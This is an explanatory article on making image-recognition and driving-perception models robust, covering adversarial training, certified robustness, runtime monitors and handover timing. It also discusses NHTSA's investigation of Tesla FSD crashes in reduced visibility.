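In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ within the budget that raises the loss most. In the outer minimum, the developer looks for weights $\theta$ that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data.

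In each training step, the program uses the current network to compute an attack on every picture in a labelled batch, typically with ten steps of PGD. It then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the altered pictures their original, correct labels. Because this changes the network, the program has to compute new attacks for the next batch. With ten PGD steps per picture, this takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training, so developers are tempted by the one-step version despite the risk that accuracy under attack will collapse to 0%.

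TRADES, a common variant, splits the loss into a term for accuracy on clean pictures and a term that penalizes the network if the attack changes its answer. The developer sets the weight of the second term and so chooses how much clean accuracy to give up. TRADES warrants the same suspicion as any other defence because, according to Talluri, later researchers found that it can produce gradient masking at some settings.

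Training for longer can undo gains in robustness. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a small network's robust accuracy on test images jumped when the learning rate first dropped, at epoch 100, then declined significantly as training continued. Developers therefore keep a copy of the model from near the peak. They should find that peak using a separate set of images, because choosing the best of many copies on the test set would inflate the final score.

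### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually give a model's clean and robust accuracy, but not the clean accuracy the same design would have had without the defence. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calculated the difference in clean accuracy with and without the defence for 186 models on the RobustBench leaderboard, matching each to an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture where possible.

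| Pictures and budget | Models | Most robust model: clean | Most robust model: under AutoAttack | Average clean accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 |

CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, and the cost there is by far the largest.

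The averages are rough, partly because only 90 of the models have an exact match. For those 90, the loss on CIFAR-100 is 14.0 points instead of 17.5. Bunzel took the ordinary models' scores from published sources, so their training recipes differ from those of the robust models. About a quarter of the robust models in the largest group also used extra training data, which can raise clean accuracy and make the loss look smaller.

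Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. The best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison gets 99.5% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures right, so the most robust model makes about 13 times as many errors on clean pictures. Suppose the ordinary model gets everything wrong under attack. If a share $q$ of all pictures comes from attackers, the robust model makes fewer errors overall when

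$$0.064\,(1-q) + 0.247\,q \;<\; 0.005\,(1-q) + q,$$

which holds once $q$ is above about 7%. If an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to 0.8%. A filter for uploaded pictures could easily face that many attacks. A road sign camera almost certainly doesn't, and an L∞ budget is a poor description of the attacks it might face anyway.

The newest models in the comparison date from 2024, and the methods have continued to improve since. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a gain of 4.99 points under a combined set of attacks for a small network on CIFAR-10, with a modest loss of clean accuracy.

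Results are much lower for models that aren't limited to a fixed list of classes, such as CLIP, which labels pictures by matching them to captions. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), the best adversarially trained version of a small CLIP averaged 55.84% accuracy on clean images and 38.39% under attack, with an attack budget of only 1/255. The 38.39% is an average over three attacks, so it may overstate robust accuracy.

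*Double Visual Defense* (2025) attributes part of the problem to adding the defence too late. In its experiments, a short round of adversarial training after the main training greatly reduced CLIP's performance on unaltered images, so its method uses adversarial examples from the start. McDonald and colleagues compared three assistants built on such encoders, using questions about adversarially altered images. The assistant without adversarial training scored 0%, the one with the short round scored 23%, and the one with adversarial training throughout scored 61%. Starting early may not explain the whole difference, because the short round used perturbations of up to 2/255 and the full version used perturbations of up to 8/255.

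### Is the trade-off inherent?

Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues which concludes that the conflict between clean and robust accuracy is inherent. In a simplified example of their reasoning, a classifier has to tell two classes apart using one strong feature and 900 weak ones. The strong feature is either +1 or −1 and indicates the right class 95% of the time. Each weak feature averages +0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, with random noise of standard deviation 1, so it is nearly useless alone. But the sum of all 900 has a signal three times as large as its noise, because $0.1\times\sqrt{900}=3$, and a classifier that uses the sum is right 99.9% of the time.

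An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.2 turns each +0.1 into −0.1, and this classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The attack hardly changes the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is still 95% accurate under attack, but its accuracy on clean data is almost five points lower than the first classifier's. More data wouldn't help, because the more accurate classifier has already learned the correct pattern.

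The argument is sound for data like these, and the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues suggest that real photographs do contain many faint, useful patterns. But the argument doesn't show that photographs lack strong features good enough for near-perfect accuracy. People recognize most objects even when the pixels change slightly, so at least one kind of visual system gives up little accuracy to be robust. Bunzel also cites Pang and colleagues, who argue that a better definition of robustness could reconcile it with accuracy. The usual definition requires a model to give the same answer everywhere within the budget, even where the right answer has changed.

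*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) replaced the TRADES loss with a different one and gained 2.54 points of clean accuracy and 1.12 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 with the same network. People often cite such joint gains as evidence against a trade-off between the two scores, but this result shows only that TRADES hadn't reached the limit, not that there is no limit. I think that some of today's trade-off comes from the training methods, and that nobody knows how much.

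Larger models generally have higher robust accuracy on ImageNet, as Zimmerli and colleagues note, and better synthetic training images make adversarial training more efficient. But McDonald and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bartoldson and colleagues which suggests that scaling up existing methods is highly inefficient, even for CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 75% and is expected to level off near 90%, so the remaining gap is about 15 percentage points rather than 25.

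### Certificates from random noise

A robustness certificate remains valid even against a better attack, which could lower a robust accuracy score. Randomized smoothing is the most widely applicable way to get a certificate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the best possible L2-norm guarantee for this method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

The method turns any classifier $f$ into a new one, $g$. To classify a picture, the program makes many copies, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, runs $f$ on all of them, and returns the most common answer. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common answer and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. No change with an L2 length below

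$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the answer of $g$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With two classes, $p_B = 1-p_A$ and the radius becomes $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $p_A$ is 0.99, then $R = 0.5 \times 2.33 \approx 1.16$.

The proof asks which classifier would be most easily fooled among all those that give the top answer with probability $p_A$. For two classes, it is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change $\delta$. Shifting the cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$ lowers the probability of the top answer to

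$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

and this stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Any other classifier does at least as well. The proof never looks inside $f$, so it works for networks of any size.

An L2 radius of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel by 255 brightness steps, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8. The noise needed to certify it is much larger than that, because $\sigma=0.5$ means a standard deviation of 127 steps for every colour value. A classifier that has to work through so much noise loses accuracy, as Cohen and colleagues found on ImageNet:

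| L2 radius | Noise $\sigma$ | Clean accuracy | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

These are early results, and newer methods do better, but the pattern of paying for a larger radius with accuracy remains.

The program can't calculate $p_A$ exactly, so it uses a lower confidence bound estimated from samples. This limits the radius even for a perfect classifier. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the rule of three gives a 95% lower confidence bound of about 0.997 for $p_A$, and with $\sigma=0.5$ the certified radius is 1.37. Using 100,000 copies only raises it to about 2.0. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with up to 100,000 copies each takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes per image. *RRISE*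 instead trains a second network to predict the result. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation and is nearly ten times as fast, but that is still too slow for a car to certify every frame.

### Certificates from the network's weights

Formal verification analyzes the network itself. Most verifiers use bound propagation, which calculates layer by layer, up to the final scores, how much each unit's value can change when the inputs vary within the perturbation budget.

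In a simple example, a network has two inputs, $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.3$, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.2. One hidden unit computes $a = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2)$ and another computes $b = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2)$. The network reports a stop sign if $b - a$ is positive. With the attacker's changes, $a$ can range from 0 to 0.7 and $b$ from 0.5 to 1.3. The lowest possible value of $b - a$ therefore seems to be $0.5 - 0.7 = -0.2$, so a verifier that uses only these ranges can't certify the answer.

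That bound is too pessimistic, because $b$ can't be at its lowest while $a$ is at its highest. Better verifiers track how each unit depends on the inputs, and when a unit can be either on or off, they check each case separately. If $x_1$ is at least $x_2$, the score is $(x_1+x_2)-(x_1-x_2) = 2x_2$, which is never below 0.2. If $x_1$ is smaller, $a$ is 0 and the score is at least 0.5. The score is positive in both cases, so the answer is certified. A large network has many units that can switch, and the number of cases can double with each one.

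Verifiers can now handle much larger networks. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues wrote that exact methods hadn't scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 units. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. Those properties allowed changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 colour values. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers used an AI coding tool to write in two months, proved 16.

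Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, though. The competition also included three road sign classifiers with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, which save memory by restricting most weights to +1 or −1. The tools were tested on 45 combinations of network, picture and budget, with budgets from 1 to 15 brightness steps, and none proved any of them robust. The winner found adversarial examples for 36 and left the other nine undecided within the limit of eight minutes each. One of these networks classifies 96.45% of German test signs correctly.

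Developers can make proofs easier by training for them, at a price. The best certifiably trained networks in one of the competition's benchmarks had these results on all 10,000 test pictures:

| Pictures and budget | Clean accuracy | Correct and certified | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |

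With a perturbation limit of 8/255, the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack. Requiring provable robustness at that limit means accepting a model that misclassifies more than 40% of clean images, which is a bad tradeoff for most purposes.

Verifiers can have bugs. On one set of vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, compared with 123 for the winner. The benchmark's designers had removed most of the cases with known adversarial examples, so a false proof there could easily go unnoticed. ACT also received ten penalties for incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks. A subtler problem is that many proofs assume exact arithmetic, whereas hardware rounds every result, which can change the answer when two scores are almost equal. Ladner and colleagues want tools to produce proofs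 that a separate program can check.

### What a certificate doesn't cover

A certificate covers one type of change up to a set size, so the size alone can mislead. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns that an L2 certificate doesn't cover all L∞ attacks with the same numerical budget. On a 224×224 colour picture, an L∞ attack of 8/255 can have an L2 length of about 12, ten times the radius of 1.16 in the example. If a change of length 1.16 is spread evenly, each colour value shifts by only three quarters of a brightness step.

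Ordinary bad conditions move a picture even further from the original. Fog that shifts every pixel value by 50 steps produces a change with an L2 length of about 76. A sticker that covers 5% of the picture and changes the values there by half their range produces a change of about 43. A model can therefore have a valid certificate for every test picture and still fail in light fog.

A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a model that confidently reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign can have a certificate for that mistake. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct answers, but it relies on the test labels, so a certified error counts as correct if it matches a wrong label. Each certificate covers only the image the tester checked, so the next camera frame needs a new one.

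### Testing again after a repair

Testers should retest a repaired model on pictures that played no part in the repair. This excludes the pictures that revealed the failure, which developers will have studied, and any they used to choose between versions. Testing many versions also makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. If an inadequate model has a 5% chance of passing and developers test ten such versions on independent samples, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The retest should also include new conditions. If the model was trained on simulated fog, testers should try it in real fog and in a related condition it wasn't trained on, such as smoke or a misted lens. If performance improves only in simulated fog, the model has learned features specific to the simulation.

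After a model is repaired against attacks, the tester needs to run a new adaptive attack, because the old adversarial examples were built for the old weights. The tester should use more attack steps than training did and try perturbation budgets above and below the one used in training. A standard attack can serve as a minimum test. The fast training method proposed in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* had 51.31% robust accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack but 42.43% under AutoAttack, a difference of almost nine points.

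The tester then has to rerun every other condition in the plan, including those the old model passed. In the earlier example, the sign camera's worst condition was low-sun glare. Suppose retraining halves its error rate there but makes it slightly worse in clear weather:

| Condition | Share of use | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 90% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Rain | 9% | 3% | 3% |
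| Low-sun glare | 1% | 30% | 15% |
| All | 100% | 1.02% | 1.14% |

The repaired camera makes more errors overall, but it may still be the better one. If an error in glare does five times as much harm as an error on a clear picture, the repair reduces expected harm by about a fifth. The maker can weigh this only after measuring the loss of accuracy on clear pictures, and a loss of 0.3 percentage points is easy to miss. If 0.5% of clear pictures are ones that only the new model gets wrong, and 0.2% are ones that only the old model gets wrong, the tester needs to run both models on about 6,000 independent clear pictures for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

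## Detecting bad conditions in use and handing over control

Retraining a model can't help it detect a pedestrian whom fog has hidden from the camera. The system has to detect such conditions and switch to a safer behavior, such as slowing down or asking the driver to take over. A runtime monitor raises an alert when conditions make the system's outputs unreliable. Monitors also fail, so they need stress tests too.

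### What a monitor can measure

The cheapest monitor uses the model's own confidence. A classifier turns its scores $s_k$ for the possible classes into probabilities,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

and the monitor raises an alert when the highest probability is below a threshold, such as 0.8.

Confidence is least reliable under a distribution shift, which is when a monitor most depends on it. A classifier's probabilities always add up to 100%, so when it receives a picture of an unknown object, it still divides the full amount among the signs on its list. Unusual inputs can also raise confidence. With two classes, a lead of 2 points between the scores gives a probability of 88%. If glare makes the feature behind that lead three times as strong, the lead becomes 6 points and the probability rises to 99.8%, whether or not the answer is right. An object detector assigns confidence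 only to the boxes it draws, so if it misses a car completely, there is no low score to trigger an alert.

A second kind of monitor looks for unfamiliar inputs. It compares the network's internal features $h(x)$ for a new picture with their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ over the training pictures:

$$d(x)^2 = (h(x)-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu).$$

The developer might set the alert at a distance from the training data that only 1% of ordinary pictures exceed. But this distance is an imperfect measure of difficulty. A pink lorry in perfect light may be far from the training data and still easy to detect. If the network was trained on thousands of foggy pictures, a new foggy picture may be close to the training data even when the fog hides the road.

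Sensor-health checks don't use the neural network. Software can count lost frames, measure how many pixels are pure white, or look for patches that stay the same while the car moves, which suggest dirt on the lens. Uniform haze is harder to detect because it lowers contrast much as a dull afternoon does. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes condensation forming inside Tesla's camera housings, which the system does not always detect, but gives no figures on how often this happens.

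### When two models disagree

The remaining approach compares two models or two sensors. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, run an object detector alongside a segmentation model, which outlines each object pixel by pixel. A box and an outline match if they overlap by at least 50% or so and have the same label. If the detector reports $N_{\text{det}}$ objects, the segmentation model reports $N_{\text{seg}}$ and $M$ of them match, the consistency score is the harmonic mean of the two matching rates, which simplifies to

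$$C = \frac{2M}{N_{\text{det}} + N_{\text{seg}}}.$$

With ten boxes, eight outlines and six matches, $C$ is 0.67. The monitor raises an alert when $C$ falls below a threshold.

Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 street scenes with 40 steps of PGD and a perturbation budget of 16/255. For one pair of models, the average score was 0.91 on clean pictures, 0.10 when the attack targeted the detector and 0.06 when it targeted the segmentation model. The best pairs, which surprisingly had similar designs, reached an AUC of 99.9%, meaning a random attacked picture scored lower than a random clean one 99.9% of the time. Attacks transferred easily between the two models in these pairs but produced different false objects in each.

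They also tried an adaptive attack that rewards the two models for agreeing. It raised the average score to 0.52 but left both models almost useless, and the AUC fell to 0.95 at the strongest setting they report. They acknowledge that the attack's objective could be improved, so a better attack might well lower the AUC further.

An AUC also doesn't show how many false alarms a driver would get. The monitor processes 20 frames per second, so if it wrongly flagged 1% of clean frames, it would raise a false alarm every five seconds on average. A real system would have to wait for several suspicious frames in a row, which would delay its warnings.

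The main experiments tested deliberate changes to images but did not test fog or glare. Two models given the same washed-out image may miss the same car and therefore agree, so comparing their outputs would not reveal the error. If neither model detects any objects, the score is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. A second sensor that works on a different principle is more likely to expose this kind of failure.

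### Testing the monitor

Testers first have to define degraded conditions. One workable definition, based on the braking calculation in the test plan, is that conditions are degraded when the system detects obstacles only within the car's stopping distance. Testers can then measure visibility on a track and compare the monitor's alerts with those measurements.

Suppose conditions are degraded in 1% of 10,000 minutes of driving, and the monitor catches 95% of the degraded minutes but also raises an alert in 2% of the good ones:

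| Conditions | Alert | No alert | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

About two thirds of the alerts are false, so drivers may learn to ignore them. A stricter threshold might reduce the false alerts to 20, a fifth of all alerts, but catch only 80 of the degraded minutes, missing 20 instead of five.

The monitor and the main system also tend to fail together. Suppose a detector misses the car ahead on 2% of foggy approaches, and the monitor gives no warning on 10% of foggy approaches. If these failures were independent, both would happen on 0.2% of approaches. But the detector and monitor share a camera, and if the monitor gives no warning on half of the approaches where the detector fails, both fail on 1% of approaches, five times as many. Testers should therefore report the monitor's miss rate separately for cases where the main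 system failed.

NHTSA's July 2026 letter to Tesla contains a good outline for such a test. In Request 15, NHTSA asks for true and false positives and negatives for two versions of Tesla's visibility monitor, the thresholds, and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the training and test data. In Request 16, it asks how changes meant to reduce false braking affected the rate of missed detections. These figures and the distances in Request 8 would cover most of what a buyer needs to know about a monitor, apart from how drivers respond to it.

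### How early the alert has to come

If a driver needs five seconds to take over, a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers 150 metres before the driver acts. Braking at 6 m/s² takes another 75 metres. If visibility is 60 metres and the alert comes only when an obstacle appears, the car reaches it after two seconds, three seconds before the driver acts. Even if the car starts braking at 3 m/s² when it raises the alert, it covers about 112 metres in those five seconds.

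The stopping-distance formula from the test plan gives a highest safe speed in 60 metres of visibility of 37 km/h if the car relies on a driver who needs five seconds to take over, 69 km/h if an attentive driver brakes after 1.5 seconds, and 86 km/h if the car brakes by itself after half a second. To hand over safely at 108 km/h, the system would have to alert the driver about 194 metres before the fog begins, because the car would travel 150 metres while the driver takes over and another 44 while slowing to 69 km/h. A monitor that recognizes fog only once the car is inside it can't give that warning, so the car has to slow down by itself.

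The five seconds are an assumption, and a test should use slower drivers instead of the average one, because if five seconds is the median, half of all drivers need longer. The alert's design may also matter. According to NHTSA's letter, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. The agency has asked for any studies of how this affected drivers' ability to respond. Tanya Topka, who directs the agency's defects office, had also written to Tesla in 2025, concerned that a planned function would encourage drowsy drivers, who are likely to respond late, to use the system.

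### Tesla's crashes in reduced visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it at all times. It relies entirely on cameras. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and introduced software to recognize when the cameras can't work properly and warn the driver. NHTSA calls this software the degradation detection system.

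NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) asked, among other things, whether the system warns drivers in time when conditions exceed its abilities.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Tesla's FSD to an engineering analysis, the stage before it either closes a case or seeks a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), which summarises the first stage, reports that in the crashes reviewed, the system didn't detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD lost track of a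 vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The new stage covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, and NHTSA plans to analyse six more incidents that may be related. In the opening document, the agency raises concerns about both the original detection system and the updated one.

Tesla began working on that update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, but it may not have prevented them. Even if the nine crashes were a random sample, three out of nine would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 7% to 70%.

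The nine crashes are good evidence that the monitor can fail in ordinary glare and dust, but they don't show how often it does, because any drive in which a timely alert prevented a crash would not be among them. To calculate a rate, NHTSA needs to know how far people drove with FSD in such conditions. It has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help, but it didn't ask for foggy and clear miles separately. The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

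The letter of 2 July 2026 contains 24 requests. One concerns "direct photon counting", a camera technique that Tesla has said eliminates the degradation caused by glare. In March, NHTSA still didn't know which cars had it. In another request, NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether each is accurate.

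Tesla had until 12 August to answer NHTSA's information requests. The agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on photon counting, crash details and false braking. No recall or closure of the investigation had become public by early December. According to Electrek, NHTSA usually finishes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would mean by September 2027.

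Outsiders may not be able to check much of the evidence. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire response, so the agency has no public version of it. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) covers data on 22 reported incidents, and Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covers data on eight.

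### Cameras alone or with other sensors

Radar measures the distance and relative speed of objects with radio waves, which fog and dust hardly weaken. Critics of Tesla's design argue that radar would have detected vehicles that the cameras missed. Tesla engineers reportedly warned Musk of this danger before he removed radar (Electrek, *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe*, 2026).

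Musk told the site's editor that ordinary radar "actually reduces signal/noise" because vision had become so good. According to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an article labeled as AI-generated, he also argues that conflicts between sensors confuse the system and create more risk than using a single type of sensor.

The argument has some force against a crude design. If a car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it also brakes for every false report from either one, such as a radar echo from an overhead sign. If it brakes only when both agree, it misses everything that either one misses. But software can weigh the two reports by their reliability. If the sensors' errors are independent, the odds that a car is ahead, given the camera's report $c$ and the radar's report $r$, are

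$$\text{prior odds}\times\frac{P(c\mid\text{car})}{P(c\mid\text{no car})}\times\frac{P(r\mid\text{car})}{P(r\mid\text{no car})}.$$

Suppose the prior odds of a car ahead are 1 to 50, the radar detects an object, and the camera detects nothing. The radar detects an object for 90% of real cars and 5% of empty roads, a likelihood ratio of 18. In clear air the camera misses one car in 1,000, so its lack of a detection has a likelihood ratio of about 0.001, and the probability of a car ahead is 0.04%. In dense fog the camera misses 80% of cars, so the ratio is 0.8 and the probability is 22%. The automated car should ignore the radar in clear air and slow down in fog.

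A second sensor need not do harm when it conflicts with the first, because good software can always give it little weight. But the weights have to suit the conditions. If the monitor doesn't detect fog, the software will use the weights for clear air and dismiss a correct radar warning.

Musk conceded to Electrek's editor that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed. Electrek replies that such radar is now widely available. Many Chinese carmakers add lidar instead, according to 试驾备忘录. Lidar gives a more detailed picture than ordinary radar, but fog also scatters its laser light. Chen and colleagues point out that neither sensor replaces the camera for reading signs or the colour of traffic lights. A car with radar may therefore avoid the lorry ahead in fog and still miss a stop sign.

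The field evidence doesn't show which design is safer overall. Radar should reduce failures to detect vehicles ahead, but NHTSA has published no crash rates for similar cars with and without it. The agency has asked Tesla for any comparisons of performance before and after the change, and for everything related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". Electrek thinks the document almost certainly shows that radar catches situations cameras miss, but it bases this on the title.

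The evidence on false braking is no clearer. By May 2022, NHTSA (2022) had received 758 reports of unexpected braking in Tesla's 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars. Tesla dropped radar from new cars during that period, so the total can't show which design brakes falsely more often. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency closed its investigation of the problem in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard. For fog and dust, the case for a second type of sensor seems stronger than the case against it. A fair test would be to drive the same car through fog of measured density with the radar on and off, and count both missed obstacles and needless braking.

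### Using incidents to improve the test plan

A maker should turn each field failure into a family of tests. After the nine Tesla crashes, for example, it would add airborne dust to the conditions listed earlier for the sign camera, which included fog and smoke. The tester can replay a recorded crash with the new software, then vary the dust density, the speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead. The maker should keep some incidents out of training, as in any retest after a repair.

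Investigators need records they can search and compare. Each record should include the software version, a measurement of visibility, every alert and its timing, and video from well before the crash. In its 2024 letter, NHTSA counted a crash if FSD was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, but in its 2026 letter it shortened this to 15 seconds. A crash in which the driver switched FSD off 20 seconds earlier would count only under the 2024 definition, so a maker that changes its definition can't directly compare totals from before and after the change.

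Late or incomplete reports weaken the feedback. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) opened an audit of Tesla because the company had filed numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes. According to Electrek, Tesla usually redacts the crash narrative and software version in public copies, so readers can't tell whether the car was using FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance system. Hill and Parkinson (2026) raise the same problem in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. Other makers can't learn much from a fatal crash if they don't know which system was on or what it detected.

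A maker can estimate how many incidents it has missed by comparing two independent sources. Suppose its logs contain 20 crashes in fog, police records contain 15, and 10 appear in both. The logs contain two thirds of the crashes in the police records, so the true total is probably about 30, compared with 25 in the two sources combined. If severe crashes are more likely to appear in both sources, the true total is higher than this estimate.

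The fleet's ordinary video can reveal late detections sooner than waiting for crashes would. If a car detects a stationary lorry at 40 metres, the lorry was almost certainly there when the car was 100 metres away, and software can check the earlier recording to see whether the lorry was visible and whether the monitor had raised an alert. Repeating this check over thousands of drives gives the detection distance and warning time for each kind of weather. It still misses objects that the car never detected, so the maker also needs people, or a second sensor on some of the cars, to check a random sample of the drives.
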